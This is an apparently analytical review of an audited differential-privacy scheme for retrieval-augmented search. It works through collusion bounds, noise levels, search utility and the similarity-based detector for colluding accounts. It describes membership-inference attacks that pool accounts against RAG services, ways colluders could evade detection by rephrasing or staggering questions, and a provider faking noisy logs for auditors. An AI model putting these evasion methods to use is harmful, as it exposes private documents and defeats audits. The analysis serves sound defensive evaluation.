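With δ′ = δ_acc, the leading term is √k · ε_acc. The combined privacy loss for ten accounts with a limit of 1 each can exceed 1, because each account's answers have fresh noise, which pooling helps average out. Adding up the limits gives k · ε_acc, or 10, which is safe but much too pessimistic.

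The √k result holds only if the provider fixed the noise for each question. If the provider promised only a total ε of 1 per account, advanced composition would have to treat the coalition as ten losses of 1. The resulting bound would be about 34, worse than the 10 given by simple addition (own working). Zhang (2026) notes in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of privacy accounting in RAG, that advanced composition stops helping once each part has an ε of about 0.69 or more. If a provider does no accounting per question, the only available bound is therefore k · ε_acc.

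### An attack that grows at the same rate

Burnat also gives an attack whose success grows with √k. The attackers know that a certain slot in the index holds either a particular memo or an unrelated document. Each of the k accounts asks the same question n times, and the question's vector equals the memo's. The true score is then 1 if the memo is there and 0 if it isn't. In this version of the search, the attackers see the noisy score, so they average all kn scores and guess that the memo is present if the average is above one half.

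Averaging m independent scores divides the noise by √m. At Burnat's setting for these values, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,600, which one account can reduce to 36 by averaging and ten accounts can reduce to 11. Starting from even odds, one account guesses correctly 50.6% of the time and ten accounts 51.8% (own working). The advantage over chance grows by a factor of about √10, as predicted, but is still only 1.8 percentage points. The bound for ten accounts, ε = 3.16, would allow a success rate of 96%.

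The attack also uses the noisy scores, which a customer would not see because a search returns only the selected documents. The ranking cannot reveal more than the scores that produce it, so the upper bound still applies. Burnat does not prove that attackers can achieve √k growth from the ranking alone, but tests this by experiment.

### The figure on the certificate

When an audit passes, the auditor reports

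ε_audit = √k_max · ε_acc · √(ln(1/δ_comp) / ln(1/δ_acc)) + the remainder,

where δ_comp = δ_policy − k_max · δ_acc. The formula uses the declared cap rather than the provider's estimate of how many accounts worked together.

When ε_acc = 1, δ_acc = 10⁻⁶, k_max = 10 and δ_policy = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, δ_comp is 10⁻⁶, the last square root equals 1, and the leading term is √10, or 3.16. The remainder can be as large as 10/13.8, or 0.72. Burnat's headline figure of 3.16 omits the remainder, so a cautious certificate would use the sum, 3.89. For fifty accounts with δ_policy = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, the leading term is 7.07 and the remainder is up to 3.6.

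The remainder matters more in larger coalitions because it grows with k, while the leading term grows only with √k. Above 190 accounts, the upper bound on the remainder exceeds the leading term. If all 400 people at the firm pooled their answers, the leading term would be 20 and the remainder up to 29 (own calculation).

Burnat calls the bound operationally meaningful only when √k · ε_acc is at most 1. Both headline examples exceed that limit. With ten accounts, the provider would have to lower each account's ε to about 0.32 to meet it, which takes roughly three times as much noise.

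Declaring a larger δ_policy makes the certificate look better. For ten accounts, raising δ_policy to one in a thousand lowers the leading term from 3.16 to 2.24 (own working).

### A tighter calculation, and two different noise levels

Burnat gives a second proof using Rényi differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise because the losses from separate searches simply add up. Converting the total back to the usual form gives

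ε = Δ · √(2kn ln(1/δ)) / σ + knΔ² / (2σ²),

where Δ is the most that one document can change a score and σ is the noise scale. The leading term stays the same, but the remainder is a quarter as large: 0.18 for ten accounts and 0.90 for fifty.

The table compares the possible readings. The last column gives the largest share of present documents that an attacker could correctly identify while wrongly flagging 1% of absent ones, calculated using an inequality from Zhang (own working).

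| How to calculate the coalition's ε | 10 accounts | 50 accounts | Most that 10 accounts could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε_acc, as if pooling changed nothing | 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| √k · ε_acc, the headline figure | 3.16 | 7.07 | 24% |
| With the Rényi remainder | 3.34 | 7.98 | 28% |
| With the full remainder | 3.89 | 10.7 | 49% |
| k · ε_acc | 10 | 50 | over 99.9% |

However, the two proofs assume different amounts of noise. The Rényi proof in Burnat's appendix sets σ to Δ · √(2n ln(1/δ_acc)) / ε_acc, which is about 526 in this example. The calibration in the main text gives about 3,600, which is 6.8 times larger, because it first calculates a separate privacy guarantee for each search. The Rényi method skips that step and so avoids the unnecessary noise.

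If the provider commits to 3,600, the Rényi formula gives an ε of about 0.47 for ten accounts, not 3.3. Up to 44 accounts could pool their answers before ε reached 1 (own calculation). Burnat says the audit software reports the Rényi figure. An auditor who used the formula for ε_audit would therefore certify 3.16, while one who ran the software on the same searches would certify 0.47. Both are valid upper limits under Burnat's assumptions, but a customer cannot compare two certificates without knowing σ, Δ, n and the calculation method.

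### What the soundness theorem requires

Burnat's soundness theorem connects the audit to the privacy guarantee. If the auditor verifies every record and the audit passes, the search is (ε_audit, δ_policy)-collusion-private for any single tenant during the window, provided that:

- no more than k_max accounts pool their answers;
- at least one account outside the coalition submits its receipts;
- the proof system is sound and zero-knowledge;
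- nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or open a vector commitment to different vectors;
- the sampler's output is statistically close to independent Gaussian noise;
- every search uses fresh noise, and no two accounts share it;
- the embedder stays the same for all tenants throughout the window;
- accounts coordinate within one window only, and every budget resets when a new window opens.

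The accounts must also keep to the question limit n, which Burnat's auditor does not check.

The audit does not establish the first condition. It includes a separate test for accounts that seem to work together, but the theorem does not rely on that test, and an undetected coalition can exceed the cap.

The last condition is unrealistic for documents that stay in an index for years. If ten accounts pool their answers over twelve monthly windows, they have as many results as 120 accounts in one window. The leading term is then about 11 and the remainder is at most 8.7, although the figure on each monthly certificate is 3.16 (own working).

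The theorem guarantees much less under sampled verification. If a fraction β of the records violates the rules and the auditor checks s random records, it finds at least one violation with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)^s. ε_audit then holds only if the unchecked records also follow the rules. A single search without noise can break the guarantee, since it might always return the memo's slot when the memo is there and never otherwise. If ten accounts made 100,000 searches in total and one of those searches had no noise, a sample of 1,400 records would have a 1.4% chance of including it (own working).

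### Can one document move a score by 2?

All these figures use a sensitivity of 1, meaning that changing one document moves a similarity score by at most 1. But replacing a document that scores 1 with one that scores −1 moves the score by 2, and Razeghi and Rahimi derive the same value for an index of fixed size. A sensitivity of 1 would be correct if the only possible change were to fill or empty a slot that scores 0 when empty, but Burnat explicitly includes replacement.

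At a sensitivity of 2, the leading term doubles, to 6.3 for ten accounts, and the remainder quadruples, to at most 2.9. Whether this makes the certificate false depends on the provider's σ. At σ = 3,600, the calibration leaves enough margin to cover the error, and the Rényi formula gives 0.94. At σ = 526, the formula gives about 7.0, more than twice the certified figure (own working).

Instead of doubling the noise, the provider could first raise every negative score to 0, so that scores run from 0 to 1 and the sensitivity really is 1. The zero-knowledge proof would then have to cover that extra step.

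The guarantee also applies per document rather than per person. Zhang makes this point about medical collections, where a patient may have many records. A general conversion to a per-person guarantee exists, but it is weak. Applied to the ten-account certificate, it allows a δ above 1 for anyone with five documents, which guarantees no protection. With Burnat's Gaussian noise, ε grows only with the square root of the number of documents, as it does for duplicates. For an employee who appears in twenty memos, the leading term rises from 3.16 to about 14 (own working).

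### A search result that names a document

A more basic objection concerns what the search returns. Suppose the result includes a document's text, title or any other label that identifies it:

1. If the memo is not in the index, the search cannot return it, so the probability of that result is 0.
2. The definition then limits its probability when the memo is in the index to e^ε · 0 + δ, which is just δ.
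3. The search may therefore return the memo with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε.

Zhang proves this for any RAG system that shows its sources, and notes that randomly choosing which real documents to show does not help.

A working search cannot meet this condition. If it returns five documents from an index of 100,000, the average document has a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing in each search. That is fifty times the δ of one in a million that the policy allows an account for the whole window (own working).

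The guarantee can still hold if the result is a list of slot positions. Suppose the search returns "slot 17", which holds the memo in one index and a harmless notice in the other. The noise limits how much the coalition can learn about which document is there. Both indexes must have the same number of slots, and the numbering must not depend on the contents. If the provider numbered its documents alphabetically, replacing one could shift many others. Burnat's definition of neighbouring indexes also includes adding or removing a document, but the auditor learns how many documents each index holds, so it could distinguish those indexes by the count alone (own working).

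This reading fits Burnat's experiments, which test whether a known slot, planted with one of two documents, appears in the results. It doesn't apply to the service described at the start, because the staff there see only the finished answer.

### The answer is outside the guarantee

The guarantee ends at the search step because the generator then reads the original private text of the selected documents. Burnat says the answer needs a separate audit.

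Suppose ten employees ask 10,000 questions each, the index holds 100,000 documents, and the noise makes the ranking almost random. Each search passes five documents to the generator, so over 100,000 searches the generator receives the memo's text about five times on average, with a 99.3% chance of receiving it at least once. The generator could then repeat the memo's contents to one of the ten employees, even if every search followed the rules and the audit certified ε = 3.16 (own working).

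### Is growth with √k unavoidable?

Growth with √k comes from giving every account its own questions, each with fresh noise. Changing either of these removes it.

The simplest change is to limit questions per tenant instead of per account. If the firm's four hundred staff shared a limit of 10,000 questions a month, no coalition could ask more than that, and ε would stay at 1 even if everybody pooled their answers. An auditor could check the limit by counting the tenant's ledger records, without working out who was cooperating, though the count would be only as reliable as the ledger. The firm asked exactly 10,000 questions in the earlier March example, so the limit would not have affected it. A busier firm would need more noise, and one employee with a script could use up everyone's allowance (own working).

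Accounts could also share noise. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) does this for analysts who query a database of statistics. When all the analysts collude, their joint privacy loss lies between the largest individual loss and the sum of the individual losses. For a shared query, the paper's method achieves the lower end of this range. Suppose Alice may have an answer at ε = 0.5 and Bob only at ε = 0.3. The system calculates a noisy answer for Alice, then adds more noise to that same answer for Bob. If they compare notes, they learn nothing beyond what Alice already had, so their joint loss is 0.5 rather than 0.8.

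A search service could imitate this by deriving its noise only from the secret seed, the tenant and the hash of the question, leaving out the account and the timestamp. Ten employees who asked the same question would then get the same result, so averaging their results would not reduce the noise. The provider also could no longer choose its noise by trying different timestamps (own working).

But employees can reword their questions. Diffix, a commercial system for querying personal data, used "sticky" noise that stayed the same when an analyst repeated a query. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that sends differently worded queries with the same meaning, each of which produces new noise. On four real datasets, the attack inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of people with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy, using a median of 304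 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries was 91.7% accurate on the 55.4% of people it targeted.

Part of that attack exploited a flaw specific to Diffix, whose noise also depended on which people matched the query. Noise derived from a secret seed and the question would not have that flaw, but an attacker could still get fresh noise by rewording the question. "Are job cuts planned in Leeds?" and "Are there job cuts planned in Leeds?" have different hashes and almost the same vector. Thousands of such variants would provide thousands of noise samples, so the worst case would still grow with √k.

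If the provider tries to prevent this by giving all similar questions the same noise, the result could be worse. An attacker who can see the noisy scores for two slightly different questions can subtract one from the other, which removes the noise and leaves the exact difference between the true scores (own working).

Zhang and He avoid both problems by adding noise to prepared tables, such as counts of employees by age, gender and education, and answering every query from those noisy tables. The system stores the tables, tracks each analyst's privacy loss, and rejects queries that would exceed an overall limit, which holds even if all the analysts collude. Free-text search has no short list of tables that could answer every question, but it has document vectors.

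The provider could add noise to every vector once, when the window opens, and calculate all scores from the noisy vectors. Replacing a document moves its vector by at most 2, which is also the most a single score can change, so protecting the whole vector takes no more noise than protecting one answer. For an ε just below 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise in every score has a σ of about 10.6. If the provider instead added fresh noise to each answer, 10,000 questions from one account would require a σ above 1,000, even with the Rényi calculation and the same sensitivity of 2.

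The one-time noise covers any number of questions from any number of accounts. The provider could also build a fast index from the noisy vectors, since that index would not depend on the exact vectors. However, noise of 10.6 is still several times the full range of the scores, and every revised document would need fresh noise (own working). Razeghi and Rahimi mention existing methods that add noise to vectors while roughly preserving the distances between them. They caution that these methods do not by themselves limit what a full list of scores reveals, which is true if the service still calculates its scores from the original vectors.

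None of these changes protects the documents' text once it reaches the generator. A service can protect that text by generating a synthetic collection of documents under differential privacy and running entirely on that collection. According to Zhang's survey, DP-SynRAG works this way. Its privacy loss stays the same for any number of questions or accounts, but later searches can't recover any detail the synthetic documents don't preserve.

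Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, keep the real documents and give each one a separate privacy budget. For every question, the system considers only documents whose relevance exceeds a fixed threshold and deducts from their budgets alone. It then divides the most relevant ones into groups and runs the language model once on each group. It chooses the words of the answer by a vote among these runs, with noise added to hide the influence of any single document. When a document's budget runs out, the system stops using it. A document's total privacy loss therefore depends on how often the system uses it, not on how many people ask, so a coalition gains nothing from having more accounts.

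Wu and colleagues answered hundreds of test questions within a total ε of about 10, whereas protecting each answer separately could require an ε as high as 1,000 for reasonable quality. An ε of 10 is still weak, since it allows one document to change the probability of an answer by a factor of 22,000. The best documents also drop out of the search first. Zhang calculates that when the budget covers a single use, as in the main experiments, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being gone after about seventy questions. If a quarter of all questions concern the redundancy memo, it will probably be gone after three.

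## Do the experiments support the bound, and is search still usable?

Burnat ran the pooling attack on simulated services to test whether attackers' success grows with √k, as the theory predicts. The simplest test used the averaging attack described earlier, with 10,000 questions per account. A program created pairs of runs, one with the target document in the index (score 1) and one with a decoy in its place (score 0).

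AUC here is the chance that the average from a random run with the target is higher than the average from a random run with the decoy, so guessing again scores 0.5. Burnat simulated 10,000 pairs for each setting, with up to twenty accounts and an ε_acc of 1, 2 or 4. At ε_acc = 4, the results were close to the formula (last column: own working):

| Accounts | Measured AUC | AUC from the formula |
|---|---|---|
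| 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.570 |
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

All fifteen settings came within two standard errors of the formula, which is about as close as random variation allows.

The match between the program's results and the formula is weak evidence about real services. The program drew its noise from the same bell curve that the formula assumes, and the formula is exact for that kind of noise. The match therefore helps rule out bugs in the program and mistakes in the algebra, but it doesn't show that real embedders, indexes or attackers behave this way.

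The test also doesn't come close to the limit set by the privacy bound. For twenty accounts at ε_acc = 4, the bound's leading term is about 18, which permits an AUC of practically 1, but the attackers reached only 0.638 after asking one question 200,000 times. Burnat also said in advance that the theory would need revision if AUC failed to rise steadily with √k while √k · ε_acc was no more than about 1. Burnat cites the results in the table as evidence of this rise, but √k · ε_acc runs from 4 to 18 there. Strictly, only one of the fifteen settings lies in the stated range, which is too few to show a trend (own working).

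Burnat also simulated an attacker using a statistically optimal test, which did no better than averaging, and a coalition that hedged by using half its accounts on random targets, which did worse, with an AUC of 0.593. None of the simulated attackers chose questions based on earlier answers, though the theorem covers attackers who do.

### From scores to search results

Because customers see documents or answers rather than scores, Burnat repeated the attack on a small index of 50 background documents with random vectors, where each search returned five documents. Each account asked 200 questions, and the attackers counted how often the target's slot appeared in the results. Pooling accounts still improved the attack, with AUC at ε_acc = 16 rising from 0.598 for one account to 0.814 for twenty. Hiding the scores weakened it, as attackers who could see them would have reached 0.635 and 0.939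 (own working).

Another test used a trained embedder and fifty factual paragraphs. The target scored 0.41 above the decoy instead of the maximum of 1, and twenty accounts that could see the scores reached 0.575 at ε_acc = 4. Ten other pairs of paragraphs gave similar results. Burnat also simulated an access control failure that let outside accounts search the index. Their AUC differed from insiders' by at most 0.022, as expected, because the noise doesn't depend on who asks.

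The largest test used a million passages from MS MARCO, a public collection for search research, and the fast HNSW index described earlier. The target scored 0.133 above the decoy. At ε_acc = 16, with 200 questions per account, Burnat measured two things:

| What the attackers use | 1 account | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the planted slot appears in the top five | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| The noisy score of that slot, which customers never see | 0.508 | 0.582 |

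Burnat concludes that attackers who see only the search results learn almost nothing at this scale, while the internal scores still follow the √k pattern. But the million passages affect the internal result only through the gap of 0.133. Putting that gap into the formula gives 0.582 for twenty accounts, which is exactly the measured value (own working).

The result for what users see is harder to explain. If the service had added noise to all million scores, any given passage would have appeared about once in 200,000 searches. Twenty accounts made only 4,000 searches per run, so the planted slot would almost never have appeared, and AUC would have been 0.500. The measured AUC of 0.539 is much too high for that. If the service had added noise only to HNSW's shortlist of 128 candidates, each candidate would have appeared in about 4% of searches, and AUC would have been about 0.536 (own working).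 Burnat doesn't explain how the test combined noise with HNSW, but the measured figure fits adding noise only to the shortlist, which breaks the guarantee, as explained earlier.

### How much noise the policy requires

These attacks do badly mainly because the noise is enormous. To cover n questions from one account, Burnat sets the noise scale at

σ = Δ · √(2n ln(1/δ_acc) · 2 ln(1.25n/δ_acc)) / ε_acc.

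For 10,000 questions, with ε_acc = 1, δ_acc = one in a million and Δ = 1, the two factors under the square root are about 276,000 and 46.5, so σ is about 3,600. For 200 questions at ε_acc = 16, σ is about 29. The scores lie between −1 and 1 (own working).

Even the milder setting makes search useless. With σ = 29, the noisy search of the small index includes the target document about 10.4% of the time (own working), even though the question matches it perfectly. A random draw of five documents would include it 9.8% of the time.

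If the firm of four hundred has 100,000 documents and a σ of 3,600, the best document for a question appears in the top five about once in 20,000 searches. Staff asked 10,000 questions in March, so probably none of those searches returned the best document in the top five. The tighter Rényi calculation would cut σ to about 526, but search would hardly improve (own working).

Burnat reports no measure of search quality, such as the share of relevant documents found, a ranking score or the accuracy of answers. Burnat stresses that the audit leaves the search rule unchanged, but the rule already includes the noise.

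At this noise level, staff could check the promise after all. If the service correctly answers a question whose answer is in only one of the 100,000 documents, either the search found that document by a very unlikely chance or the provider left out the noise. After two or three such answers, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. An honest provider would soon lose its customers, so providers would be strongly tempted to run an exact search for the answer and a noisy one for the ledger (own working).

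### What ε would a usable search have?

Suppose the right document scores 0.4 higher than the other 99,999. With a σ of 0.05, it almost always reaches the top five. With 0.1, it does so about half the time. A usable σ is therefore somewhere near 0.05, and the Rényi formula converts that back into ε. For 200 questions from one account, with each question aimed at the same document,

ε = √(2 · 200 · ln(1/δ)) / 0.05 + 200 / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 1,500 + 40,000.

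The total ε is about 41,500. An exact calculation gives nearly the same value, so a tighter proof would not make the guarantee useful. A single question already has an ε of about 305 (own working).

Zhang calculates that ε = 10 already permits an attack with an AUC of 0.99995. At ε = 41,500, the certificate rules out nothing. With the MS MARCO gap of 0.133 and a σ of 0.05, an attacker who saw one noisy score would actually reach an AUC of about 0.97 (own working).

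An auditor could still check such a service. The proofs would be valid, the provider would have added its noise before selection, and the certificate would show the correct ε of 41,500. A provider that wants both a low ε and useful results has to change the search method, because better auditing cannot provide both.

Razeghi and Rahimi provide the closest direct test, because they also add Gaussian noise to every similarity score. They used FRAMES, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and had a language model mark the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two generators:

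| Generator | No documents | Exact search | Noisy search, low ε | Noisy search, ε = 100, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 46.4 | 55.5 | 39.4 (ε = 1) | 55.0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26.1 | 62.3 | 4.6–6.1 (ε = 1 and 10) | 50.2 |

At low ε, the generators mostly did worse than with no documents, presumably because random passages misled them. The best low-ε result that Razeghi and Rahimi highlight is a gain of 0.6 points over no documents, from another generator at ε = 10. The useful results in the last column needed a σ of about 0.065 (own working), close to the estimate above. Those settings cover only one question, and their δ is far too large for a serious guarantee.

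The same problem occurs in face recognition, where Razeghi and Rahimi also added noise to the scores that decide whether two photographs show the same person. At δ = 0.0001, one system's accuracy on a standard test fell from 99.7% to 92.1% at ε = 100 and to 61.7% at ε = 20. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

### Private methods that do not add noise to every score

Noise has to hide the largest difference one document can make. A similarity score depends entirely on one document, so noise that hides the document also hides the score. Other systems add noise to quantities that many documents contribute to.

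Tang, Flemings and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count words. For each question, their system works as follows:

1. It retrieves the 80 most relevant documents by an ordinary, exact search.
2. A language model answers the question 80 times, seeing a different document each time.
3. The system counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word.
4. It looks for a large drop in the ranked counts, for example from 40 answers to 5, and uses a noisy test to check that the drop is big enough.
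5. If the test passes, it releases the words above the drop. If not, it releases none.
6. The model writes the final answer from the question and the released words alone.

Replacing one document changes one of the 80 answers, so each count changes by at most 1. A drop from 40 to 5 is still easy to detect after adding the noise needed to hide such a change. The guarantee also covers the final answer, because the model writes it without access to the documents. Burnat's protocol does not offer this.

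The gains in quality are small. Tang and colleagues measured F1, a measure of word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, on 100 questions from each of two public datasets. With a small Llama model on Natural Questions, F1 was 21.7 without documents, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the system did about as well as with no documents, or worse. On TriviaQA, F1 rose from 55.1 without documents to 56.9 at ε = 5. In some tests, the private version matched or beat the same method without noise. Tang and colleagues suggest that the randomness may help, but with only 100 questions per dataset, some of these differences could be due to chance.

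DPSparseVoteRAG, another system in Zhang's survey, splits the retrieved documents into groups that vote on each word of the answer. It first runs a noisy check of whether the groups agree with the word the model would have written without any documents. It uses privacy budget on a private vote only when they do not, so words like "the" use little of the budget. Zhang reports that it mostly needs an ε of at least 10 per answer to beat a model with no documents.

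*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) found a similar threshold for DPSparseVoteRAG on a collection of Enron emails. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model scored 3.31 without retrieval and 2.87 with ordinary retrieval. With DPSparseVoteRAG, it scored 42.17 at ε = 1, 4.22 at ε = 5 and 2.96 at ε = 10. Ordinary retrieval leaked 13 items in an attack that repeated its queries, while DPSparseVoteRAG leaked none at ε = 10 and two at ε = 20. The paper's own method scored 2.89 and leaked nothing, but the paper reports no ε for these results, so an auditor would have no figure to certify.

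The only justification Zhang finds in these papers for the common choice of ε = 10 is that the methods start to become useful there. In both DPSparseVoteRAG and the system of Tang and colleagues, ε covers only one answer. By simple addition, 200 answers at ε = 8 come to 1,600, which is far below 41,500 but still offers no real protection (own working). The per-document budgets of Wu and colleagues and the synthetic collections described earlier avoid this growth, but they retire documents or lose detail.

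All these methods work best when several documents support the same answer. Tang and colleagues suggest that such overlap is one reason their system did better on TriviaQA. But the firm's redundancy memo may be the only document that gives the number of jobs at risk. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of guessing that number without the memo. If the answer is private at ε = 1, adding the memo can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. No private system can avoid this limit, because an employee who got the right number from the service would have learned what the memo says (own working). A low ε suits questions about what many documents have in common, but people often use document search to find the one file that holds the answer.

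### What one account can do today

Attackers need far fewer accounts and questions when a service has no such protection. The five-question attack of Nguyen and colleagues reached an AUC of up to 0.991 from a single account. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the Interrogation Attack, which also asks natural questions about a document's topic. It achieved high AUCs in every setting tested, and existing detectors did not catch it. Burnat's twenty accounts reached only 0.539 with 4,000 questions, but the noise that stopped them would also have stopped honest users from finding anything.

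The systems that privatise the answer seem to resist attack without ruining search. Zhang compares two evaluations at ε = 10, one of DPSparseVoteRAG with one question per document and one of Wu and colleagues' system with thirty. In both, AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.53, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 without protection. Even the unprotected AUCs are well below 0.991, which shows how much an attack's success depends on the documents and models involved.

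Zhang warns against attributing these results to the guarantee, since ε = 10 would permit almost perfect attacks. The results cover only particular attacks on particular collections, and a better attack could be more successful. Both evaluations also compared documents in the index with documents of a noticeably different kind, and that difference could partly explain why an attack succeeded or failed.

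An auditor certifying one of these systems would need different proofs. Tang and colleagues' method would require the provider to prove 80 runs of a language model for every question, plus the counting and the noisy test. A synthetic collection looks easier to audit. The provider would prove once that it had generated the collection with the promised noise. For each question, it would only have to prove an ordinary search of that collection, which could use a fast index and the existing proofs for exact search (own working).

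## Can the audit detect colluding accounts, and who sets the limit?

The privacy figure on a certificate holds only if no more than k_max accounts pool their answers. The provider cannot see the pooling, but people seeking the same memo will probably ask similar questions, and Burnat's audit checks for similar questions after the window closes.

### Grouping similar questions

The provider does the counting:

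1. It turns every question in the ledger into a vector with the committed embedder.
2. It links two questions if their hashes match or if the similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold.
3. Within a sliding time window, it counts the distinct accounts in each group of linked questions.
4. It reports the size of the largest group, with a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the agreed method to the ledger.

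Suppose login 217 asks "Are there job cuts planned in Leeds?", login 88 asks "Is Leeds losing jobs?" an hour later, and login 301 asks "Which Leeds jobs are going?" that afternoon. These three accounts form a group, which is within a cap of ten. If nine more colleagues ask something similar, the group grows to twelve and the provider fails its audit.

Burnat chose the threshold by simulating 30 accounts that each asked 100 questions. The questions were random vectors of 32 numbers, so honest accounts had no interests in common. In other runs, 2, 5, 10 or 20 of the accounts formed a coalition. Its members asked the same question, asked it with small random changes, or picked from a shared set of five paraphrases.

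With a threshold below about 0.70, the method falsely detected a coalition in every honest run. The false detection rate fell to 59.5% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.80, so Burnat chose 0.80. At that threshold, the method also found the exact size of the coalition in all 2,400 runs that contained one.

In these results, "detection" means finding a group of two or more accounts, whether or not it exceeds the cap. With a cap of ten, only the coalitions of 20 would have broken the policy. No run could have tested a cap of 50, because there were only 30 accounts.

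The threshold also depends on the size of the simulation. One close pair of questions seems to be enough to link two accounts. Thirty accounts produce about 4.35 million pairs of questions from different accounts, and about one in 86 million pairs of random vectors of this length has a similarity above 0.80. At that rate, about 5% of honest runs should produce false alarms, close to the measured 4%. With 400 accounts asking 100 questions each, the same threshold would produce about nine accidental links per run (own working).

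### Colleagues ask about the same things

Random vectors are a poor substitute for real text. In Burnat's test with a trained embedder, a paragraph about the Earth's orbit and one about the Renaissance in Italy had a similarity of about 0.59. Random vectors of 32 numbers reach that similarity in about one of every 6,700 pairs. In the test on a million passages, the target and the decoy were different passages, but their similarity was about 0.87 if the question matched the target exactly, as it did in the other tests. The threshold of 0.80 would then have linked them (own working).

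Burnat did not test questions from real users, but people who work together often want to know the same thing. If each of the firm's four hundred staff has a 5% chance of asking about expenses in a given week, about twenty will ask in an average week. The number asking would exceed a cap of ten in roughly 99 weeks out of 100 (own working). Staff would also exceed the cap after an announcement about pay, or in a training session where everyone types the example from the slide.

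As Burnat describes it, the method groups accounts by the similarity of their questions, not by tenant, so that it can also catch outsiders who get in through a fault in access control. Employees of unrelated companies who ask "How do I reset my password?" would therefore count as one coalition, even though they search different indexes and could not combine their results to learn about any one document. On a service with a hundred tenants of 400 employees each, if one employee in a thousand asked that question, they would form a group of forty. Grouping accounts within each tenant would avoid this, but it would miss the outsiders.

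A false alarm is damaging because the auditor's verdict covers the whole service. It is also easy to cause. For example, eleven employees with a grudge against the provider could exceed a cap of ten by pasting the same question into the search box on the same morning (own working).

### Colluders can rephrase

A coalition that knows about the threshold can stay below it. Suppose each member's question has a similarity of 0.89 to the memo, and each differs from the memo in an unrelated direction. Any two questions then have a similarity of only 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.79, so the method does not link them.

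Rephrasing weakens the coalition's attack only a little. In the averaging attack described earlier, it shrinks the difference that the memo makes to each score by 11%, so the coalition needs about 26% more questions to learn as much, or thirteen accounts instead of ten (own working). Rephrasing is harder for real colluders, who type words and cannot choose vectors directly. But the embedder in Burnat's largest test is publicly available, and anyone who has a copy of the provider's embedder can measure how similar two questions are before asking either.

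Colluders can also avoid being grouped together by taking turns. If the sliding window is one day long, ten accounts can ask their questions on ten different days. Burnat does not give a length for the window. A longer one would catch these accounts, but it would also put more honest employees into every group. The provider could also help the colluders, because it writes the timestamps used to group questions and can leave records out of the ledger.

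Burnat acknowledges that colluding accounts escape detection if their questions are varied enough, and calls finding a more robust method the most important open problem for practice. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because honest users' questions would then merge into one large group.

### The auditor cannot repeat the grouping

The ledger holds only hashes of the questions, so an auditor can see which accounts asked identical questions but not which asked nearly identical ones. Burnat writes that the verifier can repeat the grouping because the provider has committed to the embedder. But repeating it would require the text of the questions and a working copy of the embedder, and the auditor has only hashes of both.

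The auditor therefore relies on the provider's proof that it grouped the questions correctly. Burnat's cost model covers the proofs for individual searches but not the proof of grouping. Comparing every pair among the firm's 10,000 questions would take about 19 billion multiplications, or more than five hours of proving at the cost model's rate of roughly a million steps a second. For a million questions across all tenants, proving would take about six years (own working). Burnat proposes an approximate search for similar questions, which skips most of these comparisons, but the auditor would have to accept that it can miss close pairs.

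### What the certificate is worth if the coalition is larger

Burnat argues that none of these weaknesses affect the certified figure, because it depends on k_max and not on the estimate, so it is correct for any coalition of up to k_max accounts, however cleverly its members phrase their questions. The auditor uses the estimate only as a reason to fail a provider whose customers appear to have exceeded the cap.

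That defence is sound within its limits, but it leaves the customer with a conditional guarantee. A certificate for ten accounts with a headline figure of 3.16 doesn't show whether forty accounts worked together, and if they did, its guarantee does not apply. The proofs about the noise are still valid, so the loss can be recalculated for the larger group. Quadrupling the number of accounts doubles the leading term of the loss to 6.3. The allowance δ also needs correcting, because at one in a million per account, forty accounts use 40 in a million, which exceeds the total of 11 in a million under the ten-account policy in the earlier example (own working).

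Nobody can make this correction without knowing the real number of accounts. A pass is reasonable evidence that no large group asked nearly identical questions within a short time, but it is hardly any evidence against collusion by people who know how the method works.

### Coalitions on real services

Large groups of coordinated accounts are common on hosted AI services. The best-documented cases involve distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI companies. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) describes a letter to US senators about another 25,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September,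 describes further campaigns.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account (own working) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | nearly 29 million | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 850 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 55 |
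| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 270 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | about 770,000 | 2,800 |

In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million requests. In a joint advisory that month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described similar campaigns against several other American providers.

The smallest group in the table has 273 accounts, more than five times a cap of 50 and nearly three times the 100 accounts in the largest coalition in Burnat's worked examples. With an ε of 1 per account, the leading term of the bound is about 17 for 273 accounts and 158 for 25,000. A limit on questions per account would not have restricted these campaigns either. Burnat's main example allows 10,000 questions per account, and none of the campaigns averaged a third of that (own working).

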